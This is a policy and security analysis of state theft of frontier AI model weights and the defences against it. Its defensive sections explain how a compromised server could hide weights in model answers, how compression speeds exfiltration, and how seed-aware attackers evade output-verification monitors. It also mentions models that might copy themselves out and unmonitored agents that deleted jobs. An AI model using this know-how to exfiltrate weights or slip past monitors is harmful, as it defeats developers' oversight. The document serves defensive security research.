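Each of the first three steps is a factual claim that is open to some doubt. The decision in the fourth step can be right even if a theft is less likely than not.

### Whether states want the weights

Spies are interested in AI companies. Constantin (2026), summarising Financial Times reporting in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. Before its shares were listed in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure its staff.

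None of this is specifically about weights. A listening device in a meeting room can't capture terabytes of weights, and some job applicants with false identities may only want a salary.

Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, is better evidence. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that Chinese AI companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). A company that goes to the trouble of distilling a model would presumably want its weights too. But distillation is also a substitute for theft, since it transfers some of a model's abilities without a break-in.

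Distillation, or training a copy on a model's outputs, is becoming a worse substitute for stealing the weights. Anthropic now summarises or paraphrases much of the reasoning that a copier would want to train on. According to a blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company argued in its risk report that closing such routes makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. Outsiders also can't distil a model they can't use, such as Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal work. Anthropic describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a model it offers only to invited organisations. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad.

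The incentive to steal a model depends on how much better it is than the best free one, and that gap can close within months or widen suddenly. The blog reviewer believes that GLM 5.3, which anyone can obtain, is as capable as Mythos 5. This is one person's opinion, but if it is right, stealing Mythos 5 would be pointless. By contrast, when Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* judged that the incentive to steal the company's weights had risen significantly, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software.

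A leading cyber power can run a hundred or more standard (OC4) operations each year. If a developer's defences can't stop one of these, the weights are at risk even if they only rank among that state's top hundred targets, and it would be surprising if they ranked lower.

### What the security reviews found

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's five-level scale (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Defences at that level should stop a crime syndicate but not a skilled state team.

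Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security did not match what they say about the risks. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her as saying the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

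Anthropic disputed how the Financial Times had characterised the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

Anthropic's reply has some merit, because an outside reviewer may not know about a control that works well. But the reviewer may also have missed a weakness, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain without showing that it is too harsh. Other outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic's August report lists ten controls that protect its weights but redacts its caveats on six of them.

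The reply also leaves the second step of the argument standing, because Anthropic itself doesn't claim to be able to stop a determined state. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic set out which attackers its current security standard, called ASL-3, is meant to stop. They include criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Three kinds of attacker are out of scope:

- State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack methods or by recruiting an insider.
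- About ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, which can build new attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about.
- Sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access.

The last exclusion could cover many people. Anthropic also offers its main models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If some of those companies' engineers count as insiders, the security standard isn't designed to stop them.

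By August the exclusions had not changed, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, yet meets the bar for stopping such attackers. Anthropic had reason not to admit this about its own systems, which makes the admission more convincing than the leaked rating. The statement is only a competitor's opinion of OpenAI, so the case about OpenAI depends more on the reviews and on Rosen.

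The "out of scope" exclusions mean that Anthropic offers no assurance of stopping a state, but they don't measure how likely a state would be to succeed. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems and requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and both controls would obstruct a spy as well as a criminal.

### What past espionage can and can't show

One could estimate the chance that frontier weights will be stolen by looking at how often spies succeed elsewhere. Heiding and Inglis, writing in March 2026, cite a catalogue of over 300 incidents of Chinese espionage. The catalogue leaves little doubt that China's spies are active and often succeed.

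But a list of successes doesn't show how often attempts succeed. Spies might have made 400 attempts to get those 300 successes, a success rate of 75%, or 30,000 attempts, a rate of 1% (both totals are invented). Defenders block many attempts without learning who was behind them, so nobody has a reliable total. The catalogue probably also misses some of the most skilful operations, since it can include only those that somebody discovered.

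Even a reliable success rate per attempt would be hard to apply to weights. Stealing a design from a manufacturer with ordinary security is much easier than moving terabytes out of a network that limits outgoing data. But a spy who fails to steal weights can try again, so the overall chance of theft can be much higher than the rate per attempt. An operation with a 5% chance of success, repeated independently 20 times, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

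### The lack of a confirmed theft

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of AI risks, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights as of December 2025. That still seems true a year later. The US agencies' warning in September 2026 concerned distillation, and Faisal's account of the December reviews describes weaknesses but no theft.

The closest thing to a theft in Anthropic's own disclosures is an incident from April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes. The contractors could query the model but didn't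 copy its weights.

How much reassurance should anyone take from the lack of a confirmed theft? Let p be the chance that a theft has happened, as someone would have judged it before considering the public record. Let d be the chance that the public would know by now if it had. Given that nobody has heard of a theft, the chance that one has happened is

P(theft | silence) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 20%. If the public would hear of nine thefts in ten, silence lowers the chance to about 2%. If the public would hear of only one in ten, silence lowers it to about 18%, which is hardly a change. (These figures are illustrative.)

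The value of d depends on the thief. A criminal gang would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and an activist might publish them, so the silence is fairly good evidence that neither has them. An intelligence service has good reason to keep the theft secret. It can run the model where the developer can't see it, and it doesn't need to get back into the developer's systems. Storm-0558, by contrast, exposed itself by repeatedly using the signing key it had stolen from Microsoft.

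The developer might not notice the theft either. Anthropic's August report describes an employee whose AI agents ran without monitoring on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs, apparently by mistake. Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so there would be no such clue. (The missing monitoring was for the behaviour of AI agents, and Anthropic has separate controls on data leaving its network, so the case is only a loose parallel.)

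A disclosure rule would help with thefts that developers know about. Anthropic (2026) counts the unauthorised exfiltration of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" in its June policy proposals. But a company cannot report a theft it has not detected. For state attackers, d is therefore probably low, and the absence of reported thefts is only weak evidence that their operations have failed, though it is not evidence that they have succeeded.

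### Whether defences will catch up

In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the security level meant to stop top-tier state attackers, out of reach. According to the blog review, Anthropic's August report gives three reasons why protecting weights is getting harder. First, new computing capacity is coming online at several providers, some with less mature security than others, and each addition gives attackers another way in. Second, AI models, which attackers can use, are improving faster than defences. Third, weights become a more attractive target as developers close off other ways of getting at a model's abilities.

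Developers also have commercial reasons to move slowly on security. Rosen says that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models, and a company that accepts the delay may fall behind if its competitors don't. Anthropic has described a similar problem with safety in general. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026, it explained that it had dropped an earlier commitment to bring its models' risks down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, because the overall risk depends on all developers.

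Between February and August 2026, Anthropic's models became much more capable, while the list of attackers it claims to stop stayed the same. Six months is a short time to rebuild a company's security, but Anthropic's security fell further behind its models' capabilities in that time.

Developers are nonetheless spending more on security. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put a former FBI agent in charge of corporate security and walled off parts of its offices, according to Constantin. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff, and Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that other employees can't enter. These measures should help against listening devices and bribed employees, but they do much less against an attacker who exploits a flaw in a cloud provider's software. Rosen wants Washington to share classified threat assessments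 and expertise with the companies, which might speed up their security improvements considerably.

People who follow AI security disagree about how much security measures could achieve. One precise version of the question is whether any set of measures could give a developer an 80% chance of keeping its weights from top-tier state attackers for two years. If the risk of theft is constant, the developer would have to hold it to about 11% a year.

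Pessimists point out that states regularly steal classified information from one another. If governments can't reliably protect their secrets, even with cleared staff and separate networks, a company that serves millions of customers over the internet will struggle to protect its weights. Its researchers also need to work with the weights every day, while governments don't usually need to use their most sensitive files that often.

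Optimists can answer that stolen secrets are often documents, which a spy can take a few pages at a time, while a model's weights are of little use unless a thief gets nearly all of them. A developer can keep the weights in a few places and restrict what data leaves. Capable models can also run under much stricter conditions. Anthropic's February report describes versions of Claude that run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, for users with security clearances working on accredited networks.

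The government versions are a weaker precedent than they look, because in February the best of them was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.6. Strict protection for one copy of a model also does little good if a thief can steal a very similar model from an ordinary cloud. An 80% chance of avoiding theft for two years looks achievable for a developer willing to keep its best model on a few isolated machines, but doubtful for one that wants to sell access to it everywhere.

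A government has a harder task than any one developer, because a theft from any of them could cause the harm the government wants to prevent. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of avoiding theft, the chance that all three would avoid it would be only about 51%. The real figure would probably be somewhat higher, because developers share many attackers and suppliers, so their outcomes would tend to be the same.

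### Planning for a theft that may not happen

All three claims have to be true for a theft to follow, so a reader could find each step more likely than not and still expect the weights to stay safe. For example, they might give a 90% chance that at least one capable state seriously wants the weights, a 70% chance that it could beat present defences if it does, and a 60% chance that developers won't improve in time if both of those hold. Multiplied together, these give a 38% chance of theft.

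That is no reason to reject the conclusion. As with network breaches, a measure is worth paying for once the probability of theft exceeds the measure's cost divided by the harm it would avoid.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that another state will steal a frontier model in the next two years. A theft would do $20 billion of harm if nobody had prepared. The government is considering three measures, whose benefits are separate. (All of the figures in this example are invented.)

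| Measure | Cost | Harm avoided if a theft happens | Worth paying for if the chance of theft is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and rehearse a response plan | $5 million | $200 million | 2.5% |
| Fix flaws in widely used software in advance | $400 million | $5 billion | 8% |
| Replace old computer systems in hospitals and utilities | $3 billion | $6 billion | 50% |

If the chance of theft is 20%, the government should write the plan and fix the software, but not replace the old systems for this reason alone. A sceptic who puts the chance at 10% should make the same choices. Much of the argument about how likely theft is therefore doesn't affect what anyone should do, though it would matter for the most expensive measure.

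Fixing software also protects it from criminals who use other models, whether or not the weights are stolen. If that protection is worth $150 million, the net cost of the fixes falls to $250 million, and the probability of theft needed to justify the work falls further, from 8% to 5%.

Preparing for theft doesn't make prevention a waste of money. Say the government could spend another $400 million on protecting the weights, which would lower the chance of theft from 20% to 15%. The expected total of harm and spending, leaving aside the smaller and larger measures, is then:

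- $4 billion if it does nothing.
- $3.4 billion if it only fixes the software.
- $3.4 billion if it only protects the weights.
- $3.05 billion if it does both.

The result also depends on who pays for the software fixes, because most of the harm from a stolen model would probably fall on people other than the developer. If the fixes would spare the developer itself only $500 million of harm, it should refuse to pay for them unless it thinks the chance of theft is above 80%, although the country as a whole gains from them if the chance is above 8%. This is a good argument for Neuberger's view that the government should require developers to do more, and it holds even if developers judge the risk of theft correctly.

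The harm avoided is the hardest number to estimate. Estimates of the chance of theft can draw on security reviews and the history of espionage, but no one has seen how a country copes after a frontier model is stolen. If the preparations would avoid only $1 billion of harm rather than $5 billion, the chance of theft needed to justify the software fixes rises from 8% to 40%, and a government that puts the chance at 20% should spend the money on something else.

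## How a lab can protect weights from an intruder already on its servers

An intruder who controls one of a developer's inference servers is close to the weights, but the developer can still recover until a usable copy leaves its systems.

By this point the intruder has beaten several defences, so the developer needs others that don't depend on them.

| Control | Still helps if the intruder has | Doesn't stop |
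|---|---|---|
| Separate enclave for the weights | An employee's laptop and password | An intruder inside the enclave |
| Chips that hide the weights from their host computer | Full control of the host | Physical attacks on the chip |
| Two-person approval | One employee's account or cooperation | Two employees acting together |
| Logs on a separate system | Control of the machine that the logs describe | A theft that finishes before anyone reads them |
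| Egress limit | The unencrypted weights | A slow leak, or a drive that someone carries out |
| Checks on the model's answers | Control of the server that writes the answers | A very slow leak, or the theft of a short secret |

### Separating the weights from everything else

A developer can apply segmentation and least privilege to the weights by keeping them in an enclave, a closed zone that holds only the machines that need them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of 43 controls meant to stop top-tier state attackers, includes a detailed plan for one. Its *Security Architecture Overview* describes weight enclaves inside an outer research network that has no internet connection. The machines that train the model, run it or study its internals sit in an enclave, which runs only programs that the developer has tested and signed. AI models that carry out their own research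 experiments do so in the outer network.

In this design, an intruder with a researcher's laptop can reach only the outer network. To go further, the intruder must get a malicious program through testing and signing, or find a flaw in a program the developer has already approved.

The enclave also has to contain every spare copy of the model. During a long training run, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) says that existing security standards don't adequately cover checkpoints. It also warns that ordinary segmentation is less useful inside a training cluster, because the chips exchange more data than the usual inspection tools can handle. A developer can more easily put a barrier around the whole cluster than divide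 it up.

### Chips that don't trust their host

An accelerator is a chip that does the model's arithmetic. It plugs into an ordinary computer, the host, which sends it work. Without special protection, an intruder who controls the host may be able to read the weights as they pass through the host or while they are in the accelerator's memory.

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights from an intruder on the server by keeping the decrypted weights where the host can't read them. It also relies on attestation, which NVIDIA, which sells accelerators, describes as requiring the machine to prove that it is running the expected programs before a separate system releases the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include both isolation and attestation among the guarantees that a provider of confidential AI services should offer.

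If an intruder takes over a host and changes its software to copy the weights, the altered software fails attestation and never receives the decryption key. If the intruder instead waits until the approved software has loaded the weights, the intruder can read only encrypted data from the host.

Chips on sale in 2026 don't fully work this way. According to the *Security Architecture Overview*, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the host's processor to isolate their memory, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Vendors also don't promise to stop physical attacks. Even with better chips, an intruder might combine several approved operations to do something nobody approved. Developers could reduce this risk by allowing only fixed sequences of operations that they have checked in advance, but this would make the software harder to write. New hardware features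 take years to develop, so a developer that wants better chips in 2029 has to talk to chipmakers now.

### Two-person approval and logs

Staff sometimes need to move or copy weights, and an intruder with the right employee's account could do the same. Requiring a second person's approval means that one account isn't enough. Suppose 50 employees have access to the weights, and each has an independent 1% chance (a made-up figure) of working for a foreign intelligence service. The chance that at least one does is 39%, but the chance that at least two do is only 9%. If only 10 employees have access, those chances fall to 10% and 0.4%. Having the system choose the second person would reduce the risk further, because a spy couldn't pick an accomplice.

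Two-person approval works badly if the second person agrees to everything, or if the intruder controls both people's laptops. It also doesn't protect weights already loaded on an inference server, which has to use them all day without approval.

Logs help with the cases that approval misses if the developer keeps them on a separate system where nobody can delete old entries. The developer also has to keep them for longer than the 90 days that many companies do, because a slow leak could take 200 days.

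Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for moving towards an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central records of all its critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Developers now treat their own models as possible intruders too, and the SL5 standard's *Threat Model* classes a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat.

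### Limits on outgoing data

If the intruder obtains unencrypted weights, the developer's remaining advantage is the weights' large size. An egress limit caps how much data can leave in a given time, and the SL5 standard calls for a physical limit on each enclave. Software can't raise a physical limit, so it holds even if the intruder controls every computer inside the enclave.

A developer can set the cap on outbound data by dividing the size of the model by the time the defence has to last. An intruder would need at least two years to copy out a two-terabyte model under a cap of about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or roughly 900,000 pages of plain text. That is more than enough for a few thousand researchers to read the model's answers.

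Capping outbound traffic is much harder when the servers answer the public. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes an AI service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. That comes to about three terabytes a day, more than the two-terabyte model. A cap on total traffic low enough to stop the weights from leaving within a day would therefore also cut off customers. The developer can divide the service among many sites and cap each one, which gives every server a much smaller allowance, but it still has to let the answers out.

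### Checking the model's answers

A compromised inference server could hide stolen weights in the model's answers to users. Where several words would fit, the server could pick the one that encodes the next piece of data, and an accomplice with an ordinary account could decode the choices. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) points out that a developer can monitor and limit this channel but can't close it completely, because the server has to send answers to users.

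Researchers proposed inference verification in 2025 to narrow the channel. They assumed the worst about the inference server, which the attacker controls completely, and relied on a second server that the attacker hasn't reached. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one partly at random. The random choices come from a number called a seed, so the same prompt and seed should produce the same answer again.
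2. A trusted system outside the inference server logs each prompt, answer and seed.
3. The second server picks logged answers at random and recalculates what the model should have written.
4. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much.

The second server can check all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass, which takes considerably less processing time than generating the answer again. It also needs to check only a sample of the answers. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

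Some answers differ even when no one has tampered with them, too. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. When two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks. The researchers found that about 2% of tokens could vary in this way.

An attacker who wants to pass the check can hide data only in that variation. If k tokens would pass at some point in the answer, the attacker's choice there carries at most log₂ k bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the leak averages at most 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits if the attacker could send any token.

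In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters (weights), verification cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the maximum. An attacker who could otherwise steal a one-terabyte model in about a day would then need more than 200 days. The one-day figure is for a server that fills every token with stolen data, which would produce gibberish and lead customers to complain. Brown and colleagues put the capacity of readable text at up to 5 bits per word, or very roughly 4 bits per token, so a thief who kept the output readable would need about four days without verification. The 200-day estimate is also cautious because it is based on the thief's accomplices being able to read everything the server sends.

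The result also depends on the prompts. The researchers used ordinary conversations, and an attacker might find prompts that leave more tokens open. They assumed that the attacker couldn't tamper with the logs, choose the seeds, predict which answers the second server would check, or send data by other means, such as the timing of replies. A developer has to guard against each of these separately.

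### False alarms

The scheme wrongly classed fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous, the most serious of its three ratings. At that 0.01% limit, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm. A service that checked a million such answers a day would have to deal with almost 50,000 with false alarms.

The scheme's designers left developers to decide how to combine the ratings into an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first token rated dangerous. The alarm went off for nearly every honest server within 250 answers. It also caught none of the attackers who didn't know the seed, because they used only likely tokens, which the scheme rated suspicious rather than dangerous.

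Their own method gathers weak evidence over many answers. It keeps a score for each server, starting at 1, and after each answer multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a telling mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. Say q is 10% and λ is 2. A mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8, and a clean answer multiplies it by 0.8. On an honest server the average factor is at most 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem in probability then limits the chance that it ever reaches 200 to 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. If an attacker pushes the mismatch rate up to 50%, the score should pass 200 after about 13 answers. (The values of q and λ are only examples, and the full method averages seven such scores.) Allowing for the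 chance that q is too low, the overall risk of a false alarm is 1%, as long as the honest traffic doesn't change.

In simulations on four models, the method caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch because they could place their changes where ordinary rounding errors tend to occur. On one 30-billion-parameter model, the method caught none of them within 250 answers, even when they leaked 0.03 bits per token.

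Such a leak is about 500 times slower than an unchecked channel, which is a serious obstacle to stealing terabytes but not to stealing an encryption key. At 0.03 bits per token, an intruder could extract a 256-bit key in about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. An intruder who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights could then decrypt it, so a developer should keep such keys in separate hardware that the inference server can't read.

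### What compression does to the arithmetic

A thief doesn't have to take the weights at full size. Compression for everyday use has to leave a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and retrain it later. Brown and colleagues studied how far this could go, using a simple formula for the number of days a theft takes:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction that remains after compression, E is the data sent to each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the data that can carry hidden material. If the developer has a constant chance p of detecting the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is

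(1 − p)^T

Brown and colleagues considered a model with 1.8 trillion weights, a thief with 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of 10%. They assumed compression to 1/32 of the original size, which they call extreme. Their figures give the following times without inference verification.

| What each user receives daily | Days at full size | Days at 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 | 188 |
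| The text and one image | 118 | 3.7 |
| The text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 | 0.2 |

If a thief limited to text has a 0.1% chance of being detected each day, the chance of stealing the weights undetected is 0.2% at full size and 83% after compression. Images and audio help the thief even more, because they can hold far more hidden data. Brown and colleagues suggest that developers generate images and audio on separate machines, so that the servers with the language model's weights need to send out only text.

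The paper's compression experiments used much smaller models. One experiment shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its original training used. The model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, but going from the usual 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

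A model with 7 billion weights did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though it also had only a twentieth as much retraining. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress more easily, and one with 70 billion weights seemed to tolerate 0.1 bits per weight. But they measured only how closely its compressed weights matched the originals, not how well it worked. Nobody has published a test on a frontier model, so 16-fold compression is a reasonable concern but remains unproven.

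It greatly weakens inference verification. Dividing the 200 days by 16 gives 12.5 days. The table below combines the two results, which come from different models, so its figures are only a rough illustration. The second row uses the daily chance of detection that would produce Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage.

| Daily chance of detection | Thief escapes over 200 days | Thief escapes over 12.5 days |
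|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 99% |
| 0.57% | 32% | 93% |
| 5% | Less than 0.01% | 53% |
| 20% | Less than 0.01% | 6% |

A developer that detects spies no faster than Mandiant's clients would probably catch the slow theft and miss the fast one. To have a 90% chance of catching the thief, it needs a daily detection rate of about 1% for the slow theft and 17% for the fast one. Verification and monitoring therefore depend on each other, since the delay is useful only if someone is looking for the thief.

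The theft could take longer because developers often already run their models at 8 bits per weight or fewer. If the one-terabyte model already uses 8 bits, compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight makes it only 7 times smaller, and the theft takes 29 days. Compressing the weights also uses the server's chips, which might give the thief away. The formula assumes the same daily chance of detection at any speed, but a thief who hurries is probably easier to notice.

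Developers can't do much to prevent compression. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist it, but this made the model only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They also examined a defence that regularly rearranges the weights so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker could undo this fairly easily for a single layer, though rebuilding the whole model was much harder. Of the defences they tried, they favoured watermarks that help to trace stolen weights. Tightening the egress limit is more reliable. The enclave in the earlier example would have to cut its limit from 2.7 gigabytes a day to about 170 megabytes for a theft to take two years with 16-fold compression. That is about 57,000 pages of text a day, enough for researchers but perhaps not for thousands of AI agents that exchange results all day.

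### Whether anyone can build this now

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes an SL5 facility that a developer could build with proven technology. In 2024, RAND had thought SL5 was out of reach. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. A diode that lets questions in can't let weights out. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important parts do what their designs specify.

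RAND's facility only runs a finished model. It has few outside connections, few people can enter, and its software stays fixed, so a developer that changes its code every day couldn't train its next model there. RAND recommends the facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. A government could use it to run a model that answers analysts' questions.

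The SL5 standard is more ambitious because it covers training and research. It is also less complete. The version updated in June 2026 is numbered 0.1 and concentrates on work that takes years, such as buildings and hardware, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard's *Open Questions* include several that matter for the controls above:

- How low the bandwidth limit has to be.
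- Whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.
- Whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.
- Whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a state attacker.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft SP 800-239, compares AI data centres with the supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance. Its threat analysis covers access, management, computing and storage, but leaves buildings, supply chains and staff to other work. Public comments closed on 25 September 2026. The draft is meant to prepare for later guidelines, so a developer can use it to look for gaps in its security but not to show compliance with a standard.

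### What isolation costs

In April 2026 Anthropic began two long-term security projects, a mock-up of a highly secure research environment and a system for verifying inference. On 5 May it postponed the first stage from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on many smaller security improvements first. It also wrote that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

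By 19 October, Anthropic had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security rules and was running real work in them to measure how much the rules reduced productivity. It had also started to put some of the controls into its production systems, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Its verification prototype was already checking live answers. As part of that project, it began to sign all its internal token traffic cryptographically, which has so far exposed one rare and harmless fault.

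The October update is good evidence that isolated inference is close but only weak evidence about isolated research, and it doesn't settle the doubt Anthropic expressed in May. The prototypes mostly lacked the physical security a real isolated site would need, and Anthropic has not published its productivity figures. Running a finished model in isolation is also much easier than doing research there, as RAND's design illustrates.

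The controls hinder research by slowing down the tasks that researchers repeat most often. Researchers would have to wait for approval before running new code in the enclave and couldn't download tools directly from the internet. Training across several sites might become impossible, because the SL5 standard bars direct network connections between enclaves at different sites and requires staff to carry large data transfers on encrypted drives. Investigating an alarm is also expensive, because the developer may have to stop a cluster that costs a great deal to leave idle.

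A rough calculation with invented figures shows how large a slowdown a developer might accept in exchange for isolation. Suppose the developer leads its rivals by six months, a theft would wipe out that lead, and isolation would cut the chance of theft over the next year from 40% to 10%. Isolation then saves an expected 1.8 months of lead. A 10% slowdown would set research back 1.2 months over the year, so isolation would be worthwhile, but a 20% slowdown would set it back 2.4 months, and a developer that cares only about its lead should refuse. The break-even point is a 15% slowdown, though it would be higher for the public, which would bear much of the harm from a theft.

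The developer can lower the cost of isolation by isolating only its strongest model and serving weaker ones to the public in the usual way. This becomes more attractive as AI takes over research, because much of the strongest model's value then comes from its use inside the company. But time may be short, since Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, while the SL5 standard is aimed at 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably not arrive before automated AI research unless developers change course. The institute's task force wants to prepare American developers to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. That plan makes sense if the buildings and chips are ready beforehand, since no one can produce those in six months.

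### Secrets that fit on a page

The controls in this section rely heavily on the weights being large, so they do much less to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques that make a developer's training more efficient. A one-page description of such a technique is about three kilobytes. Even under the stricter limit of 170 megabytes a day, an intruder could send it out of the enclave in under two seconds.

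An attacker probably wouldn't need to break into a lab's servers to steal its research ideas, because researchers carry them in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain these ideas. The experts they consulted rated recruitment and other human spying as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to top-tier states. Employees can also reveal secrets by accident, for instance in a conference talk.

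The main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each researcher learns only the part of the work they need. This limits what one spy can learn, but it also stops honest colleagues from combining their ideas. At the highest levels of protection, a developer might have to restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper here than for weights.

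Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned two years' worth of such improvements could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power, without stealing the weights. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques that produced them, so a developer that wants to keep its insights secret has to protect the weights too.

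## What can still be done once weights are stolen

If someone steals a usable copy of the weights despite these controls, the developer can still limit the harm by making the copy harder to use or by helping likely victims defend themselves. Owners of login credentials, personal files and hacking tools have faced similar problems after a theft.

### RSA's login tokens

In 2011 millions of corporate workers logged in with SecurID tokens, small devices from RSA Security that showed a new code about once a minute. Each token calculated its codes from the time and a secret number called a seed, and the employer's server checked the code by doing the same calculation. Anyone with the seeds could calculate the codes too, but would still need the worker's PIN and a way to tell which token was the worker's.

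In March 2011, RSA announced a break-in. According to eWEEK's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*, the intruders used a phishing email that exploited an unpatched Adobe flaw, but RSA would say only that they had taken information about SecurID. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA offers to replace compromised SecureID tokens*, RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, assured customers that this information did not allow a successful direct attack on them. In May, attackers used the stolen information against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. RSA confirmed the link on 2 June, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). It offered customers new tokens four days later, nearly three months after it announced the break-in.

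RSA had to replace the hardware because the tokens could not be upgraded, as Schneier on Security's *RSA Security, Inc Hacked* pointed out. Lockheed alone replaced 45,000 tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. RSA had given priority to defence companies because it thought the thief wanted defence secrets, Coviello explained in a letter quoted in Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens*.

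Lockheed reportedly lost no information, so the known harm was small. But *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011), a blog post from Columbia University, cited the attack as a sign of how dangerous it is for a company like RSA not to be open about a breach. Customers had to guess whether they could still trust their tokens, even though the thief already knew what was missing.

### The US personnel files

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees. In March 2014 it learned of an intruder, watched them for two months, and then reset its systems to force them out. But a few weeks before the reset, another intruder had got in with a contractor's password, and they kept their access after it. Over the following months they copied background-check files on 21.5 million people and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. OPM discovered the theft in April 2015 and told the public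 that summer.

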